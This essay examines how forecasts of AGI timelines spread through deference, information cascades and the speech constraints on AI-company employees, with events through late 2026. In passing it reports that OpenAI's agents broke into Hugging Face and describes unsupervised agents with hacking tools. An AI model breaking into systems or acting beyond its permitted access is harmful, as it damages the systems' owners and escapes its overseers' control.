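The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because much of what a child sees is nearly the same from one second to the next, and children who are born blind grow up to be intelligent without any of that visual data. Even if LeCun is right that a discovery is missing, we still wouldn't know when someone will make it. In January 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that language models can't truly reason or plan because they lack a model of the world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build the kind of system he thinks is needed, so he has a commercial interest in doubting language models, just as other founders have one in praising them. But he held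 this opinion long before he founded the company.

LeCun's dates in 2024 were closer to his friends' than their argument suggests. "Several years if not a decade" from October 2024 puts the date in the early 2030s, within Bengio's range of 2028 to 2043. They disagreed much more about whether present methods would be enough and whether the result would be dangerous.

### What fame protects

Hinton and Bengio could alarm people with little risk to their careers. Hinton was at the end of his career, and won a Nobel prize the year after he left Google. Bengio had a secure professorship and more citations than any other computer scientist. A graduate student who said the same things in 2015 would have had to find a job among people who rolled their eyes at DeepMind's founders. Brokerage firms, as we saw, were quicker to fire inexperienced analysts for bold forecasts than experienced ones.

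But this comparison mixes fame with timing. Hinton and Bengio announced their new dates after ChatGPT, when doing so had become safer for everyone. To separate the two, we would need famous scientists who gave early dates before 2022 and unknown ones who gave them afterwards. Russell, an example of the first kind, gave a date in 2015 and got Terminator pictures in the newspaper, but he kept his position and influence, so fame probably helps. It can also make a mistake more damaging. People have repeated Hinton's remark about radiologists for ten years, but would soon have forgotten it if a student had made it.

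It is harder to show that other researchers followed the famous ones. The dates researchers predicted in surveys moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and hundreds of researchers, some of them company staff, signed a joint statement about extinction in the month Hinton left Google. But they had all seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 too, and may have been reacting to those systems rather than following anyone.

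Hinton's remarks about Christiano are better evidence, because he said who had influenced him. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, was following someone much less famous who had spent far longer thinking about the question.

### Ninety-one people name their sources

Sam Clarke suspected that many people took their AI timelines from others. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum in October 2022, he wrote that it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines, though probably only a small fraction had formed a view of their own. He wrote that people might be treating each other's answers as independent when all of them came from the same ten or so people, which would make them more confident than they should be.

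He invited readers to fill in a short survey, open to anyone, that asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Ninety-one users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related site, replied that month. Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, counted how often each name came up.

The two most common answers each appeared at least twice as often as any of the rest. One was "inside view", meaning that respondents relied on their own judgement. The other was Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 report estimated when it would become affordable to train a model with as much computation as a human brain might need. It gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

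The four people in the middle group were Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI. Each had roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below the group, so Cotra must have had about four times as many as those lower-ranked people. When Clarke and McCaffary gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed slightly but the groups stayed the same.

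None of the three Turing laureates was in either group. The respondents seem to have chosen people who had written at length about timelines over people who had built the technology. They also mentioned the large surveys by AI Impacts less often than Clarke had expected. He thought this was good, because AI researchers give inconsistent answers and forecasting isn't their job.

The list contains fewer independent views than names. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report in one cluster, because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments, and put Yudkowsky and his institute in another. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may have been relying on only one line of argument. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular sources deferred to people in these clusters, so the tally may have understated the amount of deference.

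Clarke and McCaffary warn that their self-selected respondents probably don't represent the users of either site, let alone AI researchers. People who are proud of their own views may have been keener to answer. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much thinking turns a borrowed opinion into an independent one.

Some readers doubted the "inside view" answers. One commenter pointed out that people might claim an inside view even anonymously, to avoid admitting to themselves that they had none. A respondent who thought he had probably given that answer said he might have been too eager. He said he really had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs he had picked up from those around him. Even when he thought a view was his own, he said, Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had strongly affected it.

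### How a cascade starts

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can copy each other into an error, a process they called an information cascade.

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive soon or late. Each person has a private piece of evidence, or signal, that points to the right answer two times in three. They announce their conclusions one after another, and each hears everyone who spoke before. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own signal.

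1. Ann's signal points to "soon", so she says "soon". She has nothing else to go on.
2. If Bob's signal also points to "soon", he agrees. If it points to "late", it exactly cancels Ann's, so he goes with his own and says "late". Either way, everyone can work out what his signal was.
3. If Ann and Bob both said "soon", Carol should say "soon" whatever her own signal is. Each signal doubles the odds in its favour, so if hers points to "late", the odds of "soon" are 2 × 2 × ½, or two to one.
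4. Dan can't learn anything from Carol, because she would have said "soon" in either case. He is in the position she was in, so he says "soon" too, and so does everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob disagree, their signals cancel and Carol starts again as if she were first. So the group locks in as soon as such a pair agrees. Both members of a pair are wrong with probability ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9 and both are right with probability ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9. The probability that the group settles on the wrong answer is therefore

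(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5, or 20 per cent.

The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer stays at 20 per cent however large the group grows. The chance that five pairs in a row disagree is (4/9)⁵, or less than 2 per cent, so the group has nearly always settled on an answer by the tenth speaker. After that, further speakers join the consensus without adding any information.

If the same people wrote down their signals before hearing anyone else and then took a majority vote, they would do much better.

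| Method | Chance of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 33% |
| Cascade, however many people join | 20% |
| Majority of 3 independent signals | 26% |
| Majority of 7 independent signals | 17% |
| Majority of 91 independent signals | Less than 0.1% |

Seven people who think for themselves are more accurate than a million people in a cascade, even though nobody in the cascade is timid or dishonest. Carol repeats the consensus because she wants to be right, whereas in reputational herding a forecaster repeats it because of what others will think of her.

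Real discussions of timelines differ from this model. People often give reasons as well as conclusions, and a forecast like "60 per cent by 2040" reveals more about the speaker's evidence than the model's "soon" or "late". Both differences make a cascade less likely. On the other hand, Carol knows exactly who spoke before her and what they had heard, while a newcomer to AI often doesn't know where her friends got their dates.

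Deference makes it easy to count the same evidence several times. If ten friends each independently have evidence that makes an early date twice as likely as a late one, the odds should rise from even to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one. If they all heard it from one person, the odds should be only two to one. A commenter on Clarke's post described a similar case from 2018. More than a dozen people told him that AI was about to pass some milestone, and when he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He traced the claim through some of those people to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

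### When deferring is sensible

Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. The dozen people all relied on one source, but it was a good one, and they would probably have done worse if each had worked it out alone.

In the model, too, when Carol's signal disagrees with Ann and Bob, she will be right two times in three by following them and only one time in three by trusting her signal. Following them harms only the people who speak after her, because they never learn what her signal was.

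Deferring makes even more sense when some people are better judges than others. Someone who is right nine times in ten is more reliable than a majority vote of thirteen people who are each right two times in three, though slightly less reliable than a vote of fifteen such people. Few people have time to study algorithms, chip production and investment well enough to make their own forecast, and a student choosing a career can't wait until she has done so.

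Experts disagree enough that someone who wants an early date, or a late one, can find an expert to defer to. Hinton and LeCun disagree, though both are Turing laureates. 80,000 Hours points out that research and forecasting are different skills. In 2022 published AI researchers thought that AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Proven forecasters disagree too. In 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2048. The next year Samotsvety, another group with an excellent record, gave it about 28 per cent by 2030, using the same definition. The superforecasters knew less about AI and had answered before ChatGPT came out, while Samotsvety's members were already interested in the subject.

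People can also be too quick to reject a source. Another commenter on Clarke's post worried about "anti-deference", in which people who work on AI safety hear a sceptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus say that AGI is far off and become more confident that it is near. People who react this way ignore whatever evidence the sceptic has.

Clarke asked people to say whom they deferred to and how, not to stop deferring. Instead of "median 2040", for example, someone might say that she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, but hadn't checked its assumptions. Another might say that he uses Cotra's date because she seems to have thought about it most, and a third that she has no view and doesn't know whom to trust. Clarke also suggested asking people how they arrived at their dates.

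Writers on the EA Forum often distinguish between an independent impression and an all-things-considered view. Your independent impression is what you would believe if you ignored what other people believe, though you may use any of their arguments that convince you. Your all-things-considered view also accounts for their beliefs and how reliable they are. If Carol had said "my own evidence points to late, but I'd bet on soon because of Ann and Bob", she would have lost nothing, and Dan could have used her evidence. If everyone did this, a large group would almost never settle on the wrong answer.

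I think the best reply to the defence of deference is that people can act on the experts' views while stating their own in public. Keeping the two apart is harder in practice. One commenter observed that when someone you admire gives you technical reasons for a date, you may think the reasons persuaded you when in fact the person did. You also hear only the arguments that other people thought worth passing on. One AI safety researcher, who in 2026 gave full automation of AI research an even chance within five years, said that he usually states a probability close to his own view to avoid starting a deference cascade. He admitted that he couldn't fully separate his own view from other people's, because he had formed it by talking to so many of them.

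### Where the forecasters stood in 2026

Kokotajlo, who was in the middle group in Clarke's survey, left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes some of the most widely quoted timelines. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, is an April 2025 story about how AI might get out of control within a few years. Many readers took the title as its authors' prediction. 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but he had moved to 2028 by the time it was finished, and rewriting a nearly complete draft would have been a lot of work. His co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2031. Readers who adopted 2027 out of deference therefore expected an earlier date than Kokotajlo or Lifland did.

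In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would match or exceed the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task by 2030, and a 10 per cent chance that this would take until after 2050. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would happen by then. For superintelligence, his 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Newspapers call Kokotajlo a believer in short timelines, and hardly anyone who repeats his dates mentions that his range for superintelligence extends past 2100.

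Hassabis moved further during the year. In December 2025 he said that AGI could be five to ten years away, in May he suggested around 2030 or sooner, and by October he was saying 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* also reports that after Google's conference in May he acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. That matters to anyone who defers to him, though he didn't say that he had shortened his dates for the same purpose.

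In 2020, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away. By February 2026, they gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033. 80,000 Hours notes that this was two years later than their forecast a year earlier. Their definition includes skill with robots, so it may be harder to meet than the one Hassabis has in mind.

| Forecaster | When | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Even chance by 2030 of AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
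| Metaculus | February 2026 | Even chance of AGI by 2033, including robotic skills |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in 2028 or 2029 |
| Hinton | November 2026 | AI more intelligent than people in three to ten years |
| Christiano | November 2026 | High risk of AI taking control within three years |

The companies' own dates circulate in much the same way. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) tell policymakers that AI agents will soon run AI research without any human involvement, and support this by reporting that the leading companies expect it in 2027 or 2028. A policymaker who reads the same date in a company's announcement and in the paper still has only the company's forecast as evidence.

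## Employees of AI companies

Employees of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may have good evidence about when AGI will arrive that their contracts forbid them to share, whereas a university scientist who won't give a date usually has no published work that would support one. An employee may have used a model months before its release, or seen how much faster her own team now works. If she declines to name a year, she may be protecting a trade secret, but she may also be afraid or have no idea. Her employer also gains when customers and investors believe that progress is rapid, so if she says "2028", outsiders can't easily tell whether she is reporting what she has seen or repeating the company's sales pitch.

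### Contracts and the 2024 letter

Confidentiality agreements bar employees from sharing secrets, such as an unreleased model's test results, and non-disparagement agreements bar them from criticizing the company, even based on publicly known facts. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had removed the provision from its recent exit documents. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* adds that it was unclear whether the terms still bound some former employees.

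A couple of weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked companies not to retaliate against critics, to drop agreements that silence them, to support an anonymous channel for warnings, and to allow open criticism. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024), several current OpenAI employees endorsed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. The five named OpenAI signatories had all left the company.

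Neither kind of agreement necessarily stops an employee from naming a year, but a confidentiality agreement can stop her from explaining why she chose it. Employees' forecasts therefore tend to appear without the evidence behind them, contrary to the published-evidence norm for scientists. William Saunders, one of the signatories, told Gary Marcus on the record that future AI might become very scary and that nobody knew when. Marcus had spoken to three people who had left OpenAI since the previous November, and he writes in *Scoop* that almost everything they told him was off the record until Saunders agreed to be quoted.

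Employees may also be unsure what they are allowed to disclose. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, but Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* could not establish what the information was. Colleagues who read about the firings would have learned that they could lose their jobs for leaking, without learning what counts as a leak.

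Insiders have had more help since then. Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes an organisation that supports them and has surveyed company staff about what stops them from speaking. But the contracts may not have changed everywhere. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese summary of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees, also mentions companies that tie vested equity to a non-disparagement agreement. The eight left in different years, though, so some of this may describe the old terms.

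### What researchers said anonymously

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about what will happen when AI can do AI research. They had invited 182. Seven of the participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. The interviewers kept participants anonymous by default and let them review their quotations before publication.

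The main topic was the intelligence explosion that the Asilomar panel had doubted in 2009. Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research. The academics more often expected large obstacles and were more sceptical that growth would become explosive.

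Field and colleagues didn't ask anyone what year AGI would arrive, so their results can't be compared directly with the surveys. Some participants gave dates anyway. One company researcher relied on a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then finds the length of task that AI completes half the time. The researcher assumed that this length doubles every four months and said that if the trend held, "you can put it on a calendar". The researcher guessed that AI needed another five doublings to handle 40-hour tasks, which would take 20 months, until roughly the spring of 2027.

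Views did not split neatly between company employees and academics. A PhD student expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within one or two years, but doubted that current language models could have ideas that change the field. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One company researcher expected gradual change and thought others were wrong to imagine that somebody would one day suddenly get self-improvement to work.

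Participants described very different rules at AI companies and universities about what people could say at work. Every participant from a leading company reported regular discussions of self-improving AI, and one said that the company's leaders brought up the worries themselves. Another said that in an academic setting "you can't talk about this, or we'll, lose funding or something". A company employee's view of academia may be unfair, but a PhD student also said that anyone who raised such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

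These interviews are good evidence that such pressures exist, but poor evidence of how common they are. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through the interviewers' contacts and recommendations, including people they knew from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first author alone sorted the answers into themes, and used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to classify people's positions on the main questions. The paper also gives inconsistent figures. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve AI with advanced research skills for internal use. In the results, ten of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected this, six said it depended, and four expected public release. If those who expected internal use are right, outsiders will have less and less evidence to check what employees tell them.

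### Evidence, selection or norms

Company researchers might expect faster progress because they have seen more. One participant said that people inside the companies remember what AI was like two and four years earlier, and all the objections that turned out to be false. If this explains why they disagree with academics, academics who join a company should change their minds after they arrive, and those outside should come to agree as the models become public. But the researcher who put a date on the calendar relied on METR's trend, which is public, so at least some of the confidence inside the companies comes from taking public evidence more seriously.

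Selection could produce the same divide even if both groups had the same evidence. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect an intelligence explosion, and that those 200 are four times as likely as the others to join an AI company. If the companies hire 100 of the researchers, about 50 of those hired will expect an explosion. That is 50 per cent of the researchers inside the companies, compared with about 150 of the 900 outside, or 17 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Participants in the study said that "deep believers" do leave academia for the companies. The former employees whom New York Magazine interviewed had also known about the dangers early, and some had joined because of them.

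Norms are the third possible explanation. Academics' answers still differed from those of company staff when they were promised anonymity, so fear of colleagues probably doesn't fully explain the difference. But norms can also make a question seem not worth thinking about. The student who expected quick progress in training doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all. Companies have norms too, and an employee whose boss talks about superintelligence every week may find it awkward to doubt it. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies mostly wanted to make money from applications and did not think about AI taking over the world. If so, working at an AI company is not enough to make people expect an explosion.

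Selection probably explains much of the divide, because it doesn't depend on employees having secret evidence and people on both sides report it. Measuring how much it explains would require asking the same researchers for their forecasts before they joined a company, a year after joining, and after they left. The four former employees in this study had mixed views on how clear the path was, but they are too few to tell us much.

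### Speaking out in 2026

Employees began to speak in public in much larger numbers in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, 1,134 people at companies building advanced AI published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026) gave a higher figure the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) quoted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

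That was a major change from 2024, when current employees had hidden their names. But the earlier signatories were criticising their employers, whereas SmarterX reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially backed the new statement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, so a junior researcher took little risk by joining them. The statement also came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave people a new reason to worry.

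The request contains no date or probability. OpenAI's own statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". People who expect self-improving AI in 2027 could sign, as could people who expect it in 2060 and like to prepare early.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears "the same people express fear privately".

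Coxon named nobody, so this would be hearsay on its own, but within hours two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic gave their own views. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising AI, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally more concerned. If Coxon and Marks are both right, senior people at these companies are the most reticent, which is the reverse of what we saw among security analysts. Senior people at an AI company often have to speak for it, whereas analysts mostly make forecasts about other companies.

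Later that month Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and what drives them, released the first 12 of 22 filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, reports that Palisade admits the sample isn't representative, because it recruited through its own contacts, most of the people who agreed had something to say, and safety teams are over-represented. Also in late September, academics and company scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, published a joint paper. Other researchers can examine the arguments in a paper more easily than those in a resignation post, but they can't examine anything the company scientists had to leave out.

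### What a risk implies about a date

Most of these people were talking about danger rather than timelines, and news reports often mix the two.

| Speaker | Statement about danger | Date for the technology |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" signatories | The world needs tools to pace AI development | None |
| Hubinger | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Only by implication |
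| Marks | Extinction or similar could come in the next few years | Only by implication |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least a 10% chance of human extinction | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | About an even chance of human extinction | None |

AI can't kill everyone by 2036 unless somebody has built an AI capable of it by then. So

P(catastrophe by 2036) = P(capable AI by 2036) × P(catastrophe by 2036, if there is capable AI by then).

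Hubinger's 10 per cent implies only that he gives capable AI by 2036 a chance of more than 10 per cent. He could think that capable AI is certain by then and has a one in ten chance of killing us, which would be a very short timeline. He could also think that it has a one in five chance of arriving by then and would kill us half the time, which would be a rather long one. We can't infer even a minimum chance by a given date from Irving's coin flip, because he attaches no deadline to it in the interviews as SMARTmania reports them.

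Outside forecasters gave much lower figures for similar risks. In late spring the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people. According to a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, the median AI expert said 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050, while the median superforecaster said 0.1 per cent and 0.88 per cent. Hubinger's estimate is more than five times the experts' figure for 2050, even though it covers a worse event and a shorter period. The panel answered before the Hugging Face break-in became public, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

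### Old fears or new evidence

In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi calls Coxon's resignation the tipping point of a "preference cascade". The term comes from discussions of preference falsification and describes people revealing what they already thought once enough others have done so. Later speakers in a preference cascade provide new information, unlike those in an information cascade, but to an outsider both look like a series of people saying the same thing.

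Whether a preference cascade starts can depend on very small differences between people. Suppose ten employees all privately fear the next model. If one will speak up alone, a second will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, all ten end up speaking. If the second person had needed two others to go first, only one would have spoken, even though all ten had the same fears. This may help explain why Coxon's warning spread in a way that the same warning from others before had not, a question Lichtenberg (2026) raises in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

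He may not have been the one who made it safe to speak, though, since Altman and other OpenAI leaders had talked in alarming terms only days earlier. Not everyone who followed him shared his fear. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned some weeks later and wrote that he was "joining a parade of former colleagues". But thezvi notes that Robinson isn't much worried about extinction. Robinson wanted AI companies to hire people with experience running nuclear plants and busy airports. We shouldn't count him as another person who secretly expected superintelligence soon.

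Dated private records would best show whether employees' fears are old or new. If employees were already alarmed before July, their messages, internal forecasts and personal plans from that time should show it. If the break-in changed their minds, those records should show less alarm, and staff at OpenAI, who learned the details first, should have changed their views before staff at Google. If they were only following colleagues, their statements should depend on who had already spoken rather than on what had been discovered. Until someone makes such records available, anonymous answers from before the summer are the next best evidence.

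Those answers suggest that the fear of catastrophe was not new. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median answer to a question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10 per cent and the average was 18 per cent, SMARTmania reports. Nanda's "at least ten per cent" would have been ordinary in that survey. Company staff were discussing self-improving AI at work when Field and colleagues interviewed them in 2025. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that it was news to most of the public that leading researchers routinely calculate such odds.

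The sense that the danger is near seems to be newer. Coxon told New York Magazine that his job had felt much like other mathematical research when he began, but that by the end he feared the models his team would train next, or the ones after that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano had long believed AI would take off fairly gradually, but now saw a meaningful risk of losing control "in the very near term". He had written about the subject for a decade, so this looks like a real change of mind. The former employees in New York Magazine gave a different reason for speaking, which was that they had already known about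 the risks but had lost their trust in the companies.

### Is it marketing?

Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would keep out smaller rivals. Sceptical participants in the study by Field and colleagues said that companies have a reason to over-promise in their forecasts because they answer to investors rather than reviewers. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade interviewed, accepts part of the charge. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* quotes her as telling viewers that they should certainly distrust what she says, because the laboratory pays her.

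The charge that these statements are advertising is more plausible for early dates than for warnings of extinction. A prediction that a company's model will do the work of a whole research department by 2028 might attract customers. A warning that the model may cause human extinction also suggests that it is powerful, but it gives politicians a reason to close the company down, and after the Anthropic statements at least one critic proposed a boycott. Some people in the industry also hold beliefs that would make terrible advertising. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI staff off the record, told Qureshi about a man who thought superintelligent AIs deserve the future more than humans do, though she didn't think this view was common.

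Coxon gave up money to speak. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Axios. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives, so he was probably not trying to promote it.

A sacrifice like this is good evidence that someone is sincere, since people rarely make one for something they don't believe, but it isn't evidence that he is right. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had actually spent about three years at the two companies, but training large models doesn't make someone a good forecaster. His claims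 were also narrower than the headlines. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure on it, not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried that it would.

The reason for each resignation also matters. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Both acted on principle, but their resignations are not evidence of when they expect AGI. Counting everyone who has quit an AI company in protest therefore makes agreement about timelines look much broader than it is.

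The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the insiders' forecast but doesn't accuse them of salesmanship. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the alarming incidents all involved one unusual kind of system, a language model that runs unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few safety checks. He doesn't believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own. He also thinks the companies could stop building them and lose almost no revenue, so he guesses that their leaders persist because of an ideology in which superintelligence will save or destroy the world. If he is right, employees could all be wrong even if they are honest and have given up their shares. That fits the selection explanation, since people who hold the ideology are the most likely to apply for the jobs.

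Newport's argument is weaker when he treats the problem as a few reckless products. He can describe only the systems that companies have disclosed, while employees say they fear the next ones. Axios made two fair points, that ignoring people who see unreleased models is reckless and that their warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

### Letting outsiders look

Employees' claims could be easier to believe if someone independent saw the same evidence and was free to publish. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to its offices for six days, according to Geo.tv's *OpenAI firings* (2026). METR then published a report, so outsiders did not have to trust OpenAI's own account.

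Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who was its main technical contact for METR, and two of his colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints its statement, in which the company says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

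Outsiders can't tell why the three researchers were fired, because the evidence is confidential. Their remaining colleagues will talk less if they think the three were fired for talking to evaluators, whatever the real reason was. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three feared this had already begun. But Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies often give way to internal critics because they are afraid that talented people will leave or refuse to join. OpenAI says it is completing contracts with outside safety assessors. Employees' forecasts will be easier to judge if those contracts let the assessors publish what they find, including results that suggest progress is slower than the company has claimed.
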